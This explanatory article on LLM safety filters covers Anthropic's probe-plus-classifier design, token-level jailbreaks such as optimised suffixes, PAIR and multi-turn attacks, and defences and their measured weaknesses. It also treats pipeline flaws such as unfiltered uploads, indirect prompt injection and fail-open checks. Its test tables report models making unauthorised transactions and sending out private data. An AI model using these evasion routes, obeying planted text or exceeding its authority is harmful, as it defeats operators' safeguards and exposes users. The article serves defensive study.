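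### Why Anthropic judges the whole exchange

Anthropic's earlier system judged the two sides of a conversation separately. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first-line check was an input filter adapted from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. An even smaller model served as the second-line check, an output filter that read the answer while the chatbot was writing it, without seeing the question.

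The input filter checked requests before the model began to answer, and testers found that it could miss a harmful request whose parts were scattered through harmless material. The output filter checked answers without the questions that prompted them, so it missed harmful answers that made sense only in that context.

An exchange classifier avoids this problem. It first checks the user's message, as an input filter would. It then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them, using the conversation as context. The system can reuse earlier calculations instead of processing the whole conversation again for every batch. Anthropic didn't need any special training for this, because its existing input filters worked well when given both sides of the conversation.

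The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair because a larger model had to read the answers, but testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often. Anthropic then added a smaller exchange classifier in front, which, together with other changes, cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Escalation accounts for only part of that reduction, since a newer version of the large classifier had already cut its own compute to a third without the smaller one.

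### How the probe and the classifier share a decision

In the final design, which Anthropic published in January 2026, a probe replaces the smaller classifier. The model produces activations anyway when it writes an answer, so the probe has very little left to calculate. At each token it multiplies every activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant:

Probe score = w · a + b

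Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. A score of zero means the probe assigns equal probability to harmful and harmless. A positive score means it assigns a higher probability to harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, to show how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

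A single token can score high by chance, and one false alarm would be enough to stop an answer, so Anthropic averages the scores. In training, it uses the mean over 16 consecutive tokens. In the running system, it uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

Another difficulty is that each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the entire exchange, but the probe has to classify the answer while it is still being generated. Two answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push that paragraph's score towards zero, as though the paragraph itself were suspicious.

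To avoid this, Anthropic gives each token a weight in training that grows exponentially with its score. At the setting the researchers used, a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as a token with a score of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer has a large effect, which suits a system where one flag can block everything that follows.

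If the averaged score rises above a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier gives its own score, and the system combines the two:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This differs from ordinary escalation, in which the second check can overrule the first. Suppose the system refuses an exchange when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives a score of 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8 and the exchange continues. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.85 and the system refuses, even though the classifier alone would have let the exchange through.

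So the probe's output still counts after the probe escalates a case. That makes sense if the two checks detect different things, as Anthropic's tests suggested. The probe that Kramár and colleagues tested with two thresholds had even more influence, since it decided the clear cases alone.

### What Anthropic's cost and refusal figures mean

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system processed live traffic without controlling what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

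The table compares this system with the earlier versions. The cost of the original pair of filters is set at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

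The new system uses about 1/40 of the compute of the single exchange classifier and about 1/29 of that of the original filters. Anthropic reports that the first generation of classifiers used 23.7% as much compute as the chatbot itself, and that the new system would use roughly 1% as much on Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for the same classifier on a smaller chatbot, which takes less compute to run.

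The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the first generation to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the company's 2025 paper on that system, but in the newer paper's comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about 32%. The two figures for the older design may differ because the newer paper set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system also refused somewhat more traffic than either of the two versions immediately before it, so its main advantage over them in daily use is its lower cost.

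Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, whereas the paper defines it as the proportion of all requests refused. The difference has little effect on the false positive rate, which can't be much above 0.05% because nearly all traffic is harmless. It matters more for judging whether a particular refusal was justified. Nobody outside the company knows what proportion of requests are harmful, but if it were one in 10,000, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones, and at most a fifth of the 500 refusals could be correct.

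Cunningham and colleagues published this peer-reviewed work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They all work at Anthropic, however, and the traffic figures come from data that only the company holds.

### What changed in the newest Claude models

Anthropic sells the same model with two levels of protection. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, anyone can use Fable, which has additional safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. As with OpenAI's verified settings, the answer to a question can depend on who asks it.

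Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity. While it worked to improve the classifiers, it accepted that they would block some harmless or borderline requests, though they still caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes another wider margin, which the company calls temporary. In both cases Anthropic accepted more false alarms in order to catch more harmful requests, and it can change either margin without redesigning the pipeline.

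Anthropic seems to have started blocking fewer requests in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks doesn't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks.

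When a request to Fable 5.2 is blocked, the service passes it to another model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, and shows that model's response. False alarms therefore do less harm, because a student with a harmless question still gets help. OpenAI has a similar option to retry on a less capable model, but the user has to ask for it.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards. The checks therefore affect who can use a model as well as which of its answers they see. The cost and refusal figures for the Sonnet 4.5 trial don't apply to these newer services, which have different models, policies and thresholds.

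### What the companies keep back

OpenAI calls the safeguards sections of all three system cards public summaries of internal reports, and it leaves out details that could help attackers. The GPT-5 card mentions further protections against prompt injection that OpenAI chose not to describe. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives results on test sets but not the share of live traffic that the first tier escalates or the monitor blocks. Without those shares, readers can't work out how much the arrangement costs to run or how often it interrupts harmless users.

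Anthropic has published more of the numbers, including the share of traffic escalated and the weights for combining scores, but it describes the probe's trigger only as a threshold and some of the classifiers it tested only as internal models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment of its models' dangers, lists the scope of redactions among the recent changes to its safety policy.

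There is some evidence that secrecy helps. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, the company's own attackers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI says made weaknesses easier to find than the model's responses alone would have. An outside attacker with the same information would presumably benefit too. However, secrecy also keeps this information from independent researchers.

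An outsider can't recover the missing details by using the chatbot. A refusal may come from the model's training, a filter, or a stricter setting on that account, and an answer may come from a substitute model. Users can't see reviews that happen after the conversation unless the company acts on them. Testing can also affect the results, because a researcher who sends many suspicious requests may be monitored more closely or banned. Later tests would then show how the system treats a high-risk account rather than an ordinary one.

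Companies give selected outsiders a closer look at their checks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. Four private testing organisations used a special version of the API that returned similar information and, according to OpenAI, behaved like the product. Such testers can confirm that particular checks exist and respond as described, but they can't tell from a test version how the company sorts millions of live accounts between its settings, or whether the thresholds are still the same a month later.

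## What do token-level attacks exploit?

The chatbot and every text classifier in these pipelines receive a message as a sequence of numbers. Software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A token-level attack changes the form of the text so that a network produces the wrong output for the sequence, although a person could still tell what the sender is asking for.

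### How a word becomes a token

As Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), most language models use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large collection of text into bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. It then repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. To process a new message, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. A common word such as "cat" usually becomes one token, while a rare word takes several.

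The vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces, so other splits of "cat" are possible, such as "c" and "at". Counting the space before it, the word has four characters and three gaps between them. Each gap can be cut or left uncut, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible splits if the vocabulary contains every piece. Each additional character can double that number. The tokeniser always picks the same split, and the model learns from that one.

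A token's ID number doesn't show which letters it contains, which is one reason models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". When Zheng and colleagues gave a small Llama model its words letter by letter, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. Splitting long numbers into groups of three digits from the right, instead of from the left, raised the model's accuracy at arithmetic from 36.5% to 70.2%. The questions and the model's weights were the same throughout.

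Chatbot users can't normally choose how the service splits their text into tokens, but they can change the characters. For example, the é in "café" can be a single character or a plain e followed by a separate accent mark. Both versions look the same on screen, but they consist of different bytes and may become different tokens. A misspelling, an extra space or a similar-looking letter from another alphabet can also change the tokens while leaving the word readable to a person.

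Models keep much of their performance when text is split into unusual tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave three small models questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens at random. The best model kept 93.4% of its normal performance and the worst kept 73.1%. When the text was split letter by letter, the best kept 90.8% and the worst 62.0%. The researchers found signs that the models treated the odd splits as spelling mistakes. Robustness also varies by language, according to the title of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

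The 20 benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, so these results don't show whether refusals survive as well as understanding does. Refusals may be more fragile, since safety training can miss requests in unfamiliar forms.

### One network's decision

A chatbot learns from training examples when to refuse, and a filter learns when to flag a message, so either can be wrong about text unlike those examples. An attacker may try to make the input filter give a harmful message a low score, or make the chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. The two networks have different weights and often different tokenisers, so a change that misleads one may not affect the other, and a change that misleads the chatbot may make the filter more likely to flag the message.

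The chatbot also has to understand the altered message, or its answer will be useless. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, put 160 forbidden questions to eight models. When they translated the questions into a language that is rare in training data, GPT-3.5 answered 79% and GPT-4 answered 76%, while the other six models each answered at most 21%. GPT-4 answered 38% of the questions even without an attack, because the set included milder topics such as politics. The researchers attribute the gap between models to OpenAI's models understanding the translated text better.

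These models are now old, but the same imbalance can occur whenever a small filter guards a much more capable chatbot. The chatbot may be able to decode a disguised request that the filter can't.

### Optimised suffixes

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced an attack that appends seemingly meaningless text to a request the model would normally refuse. A program repeatedly adjusts this suffix to make a compliant answer more probable. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. Calculating them requires access to the model's weights. The attack showed that text with no argument, threat or story could undo a refusal.

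The method looked less powerful in later tests. Chu and colleagues optimised suffixes against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, and 87% of the attacks succeeded. On seven other models, the same prompts succeeded 34% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the questions without a suffix. Zou and colleagues had presented their suffixes as transferable between models. The poor transfer here may be partly because Chu and colleagues tailored each suffix to one question and one model. The success rate of an attack that produces readable prompts fell from 98% on Vicuna to 51% on the other models, still above the 39% baseline. Chu and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer more through their meaning than through their tokens.

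Optimising a suffix is also slow. The method took about 36 hours for the 160 questions, the longest of the ten methods they timed.

Wang and colleagues later optimised suffixes against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Only 13% of these attacks succeeded when there was no guardrail, even though the optimiser had full access to the model's weights. Two of the guardrails they tested cut the rate to zero.

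These results don't show that suffixes are harmless, because the researchers optimised them against the chatbot alone and then checked whether a filter caught them. An attacker who also had the filter's weights could optimise suffixes against both, and many of the filters in these studies are open models that anyone can download.

### Attacks that leave the text readable

A meaning-level attack misleads the model about the situation. For example, the assistant in OpenAI's guide may discuss dogs but may not recommend breeds. A user could ask it for a short story in which a vet advises a new owner, and the vet might name three suitable breeds. The request uses only ordinary words, and the user gets the advice they wanted because the assistant treats the task as fiction.

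*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines such attacks as prompts that are fluent, about as predictable as ordinary writing, and free of any short passage whose removal would stop the attack from working. An optimised suffix normally doesn't fit this definition, because it is gibberish confined to one place.

Researchers disagree about how to classify some attacks, such as PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts and revises them based on the target's replies. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with token-level attacks because a machine optimises the prompts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, classify it as working on the whole prompt. This second classification is more useful for choosing defences. PAIR's prompts are readable, so a filter that looks for strange text will miss them even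 though a machine optimised them.

Meaning-level attacks are harder than token-level attacks to separate from legitimate use. A novelist may ask for the same scene with the vet, in the same words, because they want it for a story. A filter that checks only the message can't block the attacker without also blocking the novelist.

### Cleaning up the text

The simplest defence against token-level attacks is normalisation, which converts different versions of a text into one standard form before a network processes it. A normaliser can store every é the same way, collapse repeated spaces and replace look-alike letters. Wong and colleagues describe normalisers that also decode encoded text and remove separators inserted within words.

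Normalisation only undoes changes its developer anticipated, and it can damage legitimate text. Removing accents turns "résumé" into "resume", and removing odd spacing can break computer code. The service also has to give the cleaned text to both the filter and the chatbot, or they will process different messages, which is a fault in how the checks are connected.

Paraphrasing goes further by replacing the user's wording, for example by swapping in synonyms or translating the message into another language and back. This is likely to destroy an optimised suffix, which depends on exact tokens. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rewriting cut attack success by 60–80% on standard tests. But a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the chatbot would still receive the request for a story about a vet.

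### Flagging improbable text

Another approach leaves the text alone and measures how surprising it is. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model calculates the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the filter combines them:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p over all tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is each token's probability. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. According to Pratap and colleagues, an early study of the method found that nearly 90% of optimised suffix strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

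Because the formula averages over the whole message, ordinary text can dilute a strange passage. If a message has 50 tokens with a probability of one in 20 each, followed by 20 tokens with a probability of one in 5,000 each, its perplexity is only about 97. Some filters therefore score short stretches of text separately, but this risks flagging a harmless message for one odd name or a line of code.

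Wang and colleagues tested a filter that flagged a prompt only if its overall perplexity exceeded the highest found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught 38% of the optimised suffixes and none of the other eight types of attack. Of the 13 guardrail set-ups, it had the lowest false positive rate on harmless prompts that look harmful, and it added almost no delay. A service could reasonably keep such a filter as a fast first check against optimised suffixes.

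Improbable text isn't always hostile. The perplexity check that Chu and colleagues tested blocked 86% of the questions they had translated into a rare language, but only 2% of PAIR's prompts. It would presumably block many honest questions in that language too. But the filter that Wang and colleagues tested let through all 315 prompts in Bengali, so whether a filter blocks text in a given language seems to depend on the threshold and on the model that calculates the probabilities.

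In the most recent of these tests, Pratap and colleagues used only readable attacks. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their perplexity filter, which scored the text in windows of ten tokens, flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. They report this as no detections in 3,000 records, but the records are the same 100 prompts counted once for each combination of model and threshold.

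The attack success rates in that test changed even though the filter never flagged anything. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate was 24% without the filter and 11% with it. That fall must have a cause other than the filter, such as chance variation between runs, so changes of a similar size elsewhere in the study are weak evidence that a defence helped or harmed.

### Scrambling and trimming the prompt

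Some defences work because optimised suffixes are fragile. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, collects the chatbot's responses and takes a majority vote on whether the attack has worked. Its designers reported that suffix attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time when SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters.

Voting helps when scrambling stops the attack on most copies and hurts when it stops the attack on only a few. Suppose the program makes ten copies, the changes in each are independent, and the defence works if at least five copies no longer produce a harmful answer. If scrambling stops the attack on each copy with a probability of 80%, the defence works 99.4% of the time. If the probability is 10%, it works about 0.2% of the time. Suffixes are close to the first case, because a few wrong characters ruin them. Readable attacks are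 closer to the second, because a chatbot that copes with typing errors will still understand the request. Running the chatbot ten times also takes about ten times as much computation.

In Wang and colleagues' test, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 13% to 2%. But the average success rate across all nine types of attack rose from 23.7% to 30.3%. One attack, which is spread over several messages, accounts for the whole rise, and the average for the other eight barely changed.

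Erase-and-check removes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a filter on each shortened version. If the attack is a suffix of at most d tokens, one of those versions is the original request. The filter is therefore at least as likely to catch the attacked prompt as the original request. Few defences have a mathematical guarantee like this, but it holds only for suffixes of up to d tokens.

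Under this method, the service blocks a prompt if the filter flags any version of it. As with a backstop, the extra checks can add false alarms but can't remove any. With 20 shortened versions plus the original, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly block 19% of harmless prompts if its errors were independent. The real figure should be much lower because the versions are nearly identical.

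Pratap and colleagues tried both defences on their 100 readable prompts. They also tried a defence that paraphrases the prompt and another that masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in.

| Defence | Average attack success across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 16.0% |
| Masking and refilling | 10.7% |

Erase-and-check gave the same average attack success rate whether it could remove 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as expected if the attack had no removable part. Masking halved the success rate on IBM's Granite 4.1, from 56% to 28%, but the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%. The paper argues that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe because attack success rose from 24% to 38%, but that 14-point increase is only one point more than the change under the filter that never flagged anything.

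Four of the six models refused all 100 readable attack prompts without any defence, and the choice of model mattered more here than the choice of defence. However, the prompts were already public, and nobody had adapted them to these models. When the researchers spread requests over four turns, all six models gave harmful answers in some conversations, from 5% for the most resistant model to about 76% for the least.

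### Training on known attacks

Adversarial training adds examples of attacks, paired with the correct responses, to a network's training data, so that a chatbot learns to refuse them or a filter learns to flag them. Unlike normalisation, it can work on readable attacks as well as strange text, but the network learns most about attacks that resemble the examples.

Meta trained Prompt Guard, a very small classifier, to recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections. In Wang and colleagues' test, it caught all 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, many of them presumably similar to its training data, but missed 94% of the fluent prompts that another language model wrote for the test. Chu and colleagues also found that Prompt Guard stopped nearly every attack built from a well-known template but few of the newly written ones.

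The table gives the share of prompts that five input filters, all from 2025 or earlier, let through in Wang and colleagues' test. GuardReasoner is the filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Input filter | Optimised suffixes | Fluent prompts written by a model | Requests spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 94% | 99.5% |
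| Llama Guard | 39% | 46% | 97% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 6% | 76% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 7% | 74% |

The last three filters are language models that judge what a prompt asks for, and two of them caught more than 90% of the fluent prompts. Fluency therefore protects an attack mainly from filters that look for strange or familiar text. Spreading a request over several turns protected it from all five filters. The chatbot still refused many of the prompts that got through.

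Training the chatbot itself seems to have similar limits. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks in early 2024. After an update in February, most of the hand-written jailbreaks and disguised requests became much less effective, while PAIR and two other methods that generate new prompts remained about as effective as before. OpenAI didn't say what had changed, so the researchers could only infer the link to safety training.

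### Judging the answer

An output filter doesn't have to detect the attack itself, because the suffix or cover story is in the prompt, while a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. This suggests that filters should do better on answers than on prompts, but the evidence is mixed.

Wang and colleagues tested GuardReasoner as an input filter, which judges the prompt, and as an output filter, which judges the answer. When requests were broken into disguised fragments, 3% of attacks succeeded against the output filter, compared with 8% against the input filter. The output filter did worse against variations on known jailbreak templates, with 5% succeeding instead of 1%. A template is easy to recognise in a prompt but leaves little trace in the answer. A disguised request is easier to detect from the answer, since the chatbot may respond in plain language. Averaged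 over all nine types of attack, the success rates were almost equal, at 13.5% for the input filter and 14.1% for the output filter.

GuardReasoner did not help against X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models plan a conversation and revise their approach as it goes on. The attack succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and at least 92% of the time with GuardReasoner as either the first-line or the second-line guardrail.

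An output filter is also a network that has learned its decision rule, and users can influence the text it classifies by asking for an answer in an unusual style or format. The filter may then misclassify the answer for the same reasons that an input filter misclassifies a strange prompt. Normalising the answer before filtering can help with unusual spelling and spacing, but it doesn't help when the answer is a story in which a vet gives advice, because the filter still has to recognise that the advice would work just as well outside the story.

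## What do attacks on system components exploit?

A filter can classify everything it receives correctly and still fail to protect a service. The software around it determines what text it receives, when it runs and what happens to its verdict. A component attack exploits a mistake in this software. The attacker doesn't need strange spelling or a persuasive story to fool the filter, because the filter never gets the information it needs, or its verdict arrives too late or has no effect.

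Developers make at least six assumptions when they connect checks to a chatbot, and any of them can be false. For example, suppose a pet shop puts the assistant from OpenAI's guardrails guide on its website. The assistant is allowed to discuss dogs but not to recommend breeds, and it runs on a model the shop rents from a provider. Naming a breed is harmless, but the same faults can occur in services where a wrong answer could do harm.

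### Text that no filter reads

The simplest assumption these attacks exploit is that a check examines everything the model reads. The pet shop's input filter examines what customers type. Later, the shop lets customers upload files but doesn't connect the uploads to the filter. A customer types "Please answer the question in this file", and the file contains a question about which breed to buy. The filter correctly passes the typed message, and the model answers the question in the file.

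Images, search results, emails and the output of other tools can reach a model this way. Many contain text written by strangers, which is how indirect prompt injections arrive. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 such injections against OpenAI's models in coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI reports that with 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled. It isn't clear from these figures whether a check missed the planted text or never received it.

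Hostile text can also be in places a developer wouldn't think of as input. In another OpenAI test, a model had a browsing task but no internet connection. It could still open a simulated message board stored in the browser's local cache, where planted messages encouraged it to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

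A developer can fix an unchecked channel by putting the check where the software assembles the model's input, so that input from any new feature has to pass through it. A probe gets similar coverage automatically, because the model's activations depend on everything the model reads, including files and tool results. However, a probe trained mostly on typed conversations may misjudge other material.

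### Stopping data from leaving through the browser

Information can also leak through channels that no check covers. A browser's request for a live web page can carry information to whoever runs the site. If a chatbot has read a user's email and then follows a planted instruction to visit a page, the request could disclose something private. An output filter that examines only the final answer wouldn't detect this.

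The switch to stored pages in GPT-5, described earlier, fixes this. According to OpenAI, it prevents further live requests through the browser while sensitive content is in the model's context. The software only has to record whether the model has called a connector, so rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker.

The rule's drawback is that a stored page may be out of date or missing. The rule also covers only the browser, so a tool that sends email needs its own restriction. A stored page can still contain planted instructions that distort the chatbot's answer, as the stored message board could, so OpenAI also trains its models to ignore such instructions. OpenAI says it may change the browsing rule as that training and other protections improve.

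### Half a conversation

A check may also receive less of the conversation than the model does. Suppose a customer lists three breeds and asks which would suit a small flat, and the assistant replies, "The second one." An output filter that receives only the reply has no breed to detect, so it has to let the reply through, as would a person who read only those three words.

Anthropic's earlier system judged questions and answers separately. Anthropic attributes part of that system's weakness to attacks in which the answer looked harmless unless read with the question. The company replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation.

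Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by having people try to break them. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and two in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the separate filters' rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, and chance alone would give two or fewer roughly a fifth of the time. The counts therefore suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break, but they aren't strong evidence by themselves.

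The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt this mattered much. The new design used a larger classifier to read the answers, which may explain some of the improvement. The better argument for the repair is that, without the context, even a larger output filter couldn't work out what "the second one" meant. Anthropic reused its standard input classifier without special training, so the main change was in what the classifier received.

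Sometimes a check needs more context than the model has, as when a user spreads a plan over several conversations. OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra also covers plans spread over several accounts, products and tools. For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the biological version of this risk to be low because novices in its tests gained no significant advantage. That result doesn't show that the risk is low for Astra, because Astra is more capable and the concern is cyberattacks.

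### A model that understands more than its filter

Suppose the pet shop's chatbot understands Welsh but its small filter was trained only on English. A customer who asks in Welsh for a breed recommendation will probably get one, without trying to evade the filter. The filter received the whole message in time but couldn't interpret it.

A service can create this fault by upgrading the chatbot but not the filter. The new model might handle more languages or longer documents, and tests run before the upgrade would not cover those abilities.

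Attackers who disguise a request or an answer rely on the same gap, but the disguise also makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack. With two attack methods that split up the request and disguised the answer, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. Guessing would score about 25% with four options per question, so the second method left little of the model's ability for an attacker to exploit.

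That makes disguise less useful to an attacker but isn't reliable protection. The difference between the two methods concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less. More capable models may also lose less accuracy when they work with disguised text, which would widen the gap unless their filters also improved.

A larger filter narrows the gap but costs more to run. A probe may narrow it at very little cost, since it uses the chatbot's own processing of the text. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are also harder to manipulate than its output. More simply, the shop could accept only English until its filter can handle Welsh. This would work immediately, but customers couldn't use Welsh in the meantime.

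### A correct verdict that comes too late

The pet shop could run its output filter while the answer appears on screen, but short answers are the hardest to stop in time. If the reply begins "A greyhound would suit you", the filter might correctly stop it after the sixth word, when the customer already has the recommendation.

Withholding the whole reply until a check finishes avoids this, and OpenAI does so for some flagged users. In its guide for developers on safety checks, OpenAI describes the delay as an early, fairly mild response to suspected misuse and suggests showing a loading symbol so the wait doesn't look like a fault.

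The order is different for some customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, another guide for developers, warns that an error may arrive partway through a reply. The developer's software may already have displayed some of the text by then, and removing it from the screen doesn't help if the user has read or copied it.

Late verdicts are a greater problem when the chatbot can act. According to the same guide, developers of services that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions should review each proposed tool call before the software executes it. The software should deny unauthorised actions and hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval. Astra's own misalignment monitor, by contrast, doesn't hold actions back.

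Another option is to tell the model when to stop and ask. OpenAI gives its models a confirmation policy that requires the user's approval before certain purchases and messages. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table gives the share of tests with each unwanted outcome.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
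|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions but made almost no difference to how often Astra sent out private data. This may be because a purchase is easy to recognise, while a data leak can look like an ordinary message. The policy is an instruction, so it works only when the model identifies a case where it applies. Software that holds every payment until the user approves it doesn't rely on the model to do this. But it interrupts users more often, and people who see many approval requests may start approving them without reading them.

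### When a check is slow or down

Checks often run on separate computers, which can fail. Suppose the pet shop's program waits two seconds for the output filter, then displays the answer even if the filter hasn't finished. On a busy Saturday the filter takes three seconds, so every answer appears unchecked. The shop's records contain no blocked recommendations for that day, which staff could easily mistake for good behaviour by the chatbot.

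A system fails open if it continues without a verdict and fails closed if it stops. OpenAI's cybersecurity guide advises developers to make the review of tool calls fail closed. The guide doesn't describe an outage that led to harm, so there is less documented evidence for failing open than for missing context.

OpenAI said both of GPT-5's biology checks were more than 99.9% reliable. If that means each check returns a verdict on more than 99.9% of requests, up to 1,000 in every million could still lack one. These gaps would be of little use to an attacker if they were spread at random, but failures tend to cluster when a system is overloaded, and during an outage no request would get a verdict.

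If the system fails closed, however, every filter outage also takes the chatbot offline, and anyone who can overload the filter can shut down the service. The right choice therefore depends on what the chatbot can do. When its main filter is down, the pet shop might fall back on a list of breed names to filter conversation but refuse to process orders. It should also count the answers it sends and the verdicts it receives, and raise an alarm if the numbers differ. This would have revealed the problem on Saturday.

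### Flags on the wrong person

Account-level enforcement relies on flags leading to the person responsible. The pet shop's 10,000 customers may look like one account to the provider. If each customer sends ten messages a day and the provider's checks have a false positive rate of 0.05%, the account collects about 50 false alarms a day. That could look like persistent misuse, although hardly any customer would have triggered more than one.

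OpenAI acknowledges that it can struggle to tell whether a developer is seeking harmful biological information or one of the developer's users is doing so without the developer's knowledge. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If these requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

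The fix is the end-user identifier described earlier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making it by hashing the user's name or email address. A hash is a calculation that always turns the same input into the same code, so the provider can recognise a returning user without receiving their name or address. The need for this isn't new, since OpenAI says the identifier replaced an older field with the same purpose.

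An identifier lets OpenAI restrict one person's access to its advanced cybersecurity models, after human review and warnings, without suspending the organisation. It also helps with detection, because 20 flags from one person are more informative than 20 flags scattered among thousands of people.

But the identifier is only as reliable as the developer's records. OpenAI recommends it but doesn't generally require it. For visitors who haven't logged in, a developer can send a session ID, but this can't link two visits by the same person. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or between sessions. If the shop's text and image features send different codes for the same customer, that customer's flags are split between two records and might not reach the threshold for action in either.

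OpenAI also relies on developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A wrongful block can be hard to correct. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier under its GPT-5 safety checks. Its cybersecurity restrictions are milder. They last seven days, and customers who need access sooner can appeal.

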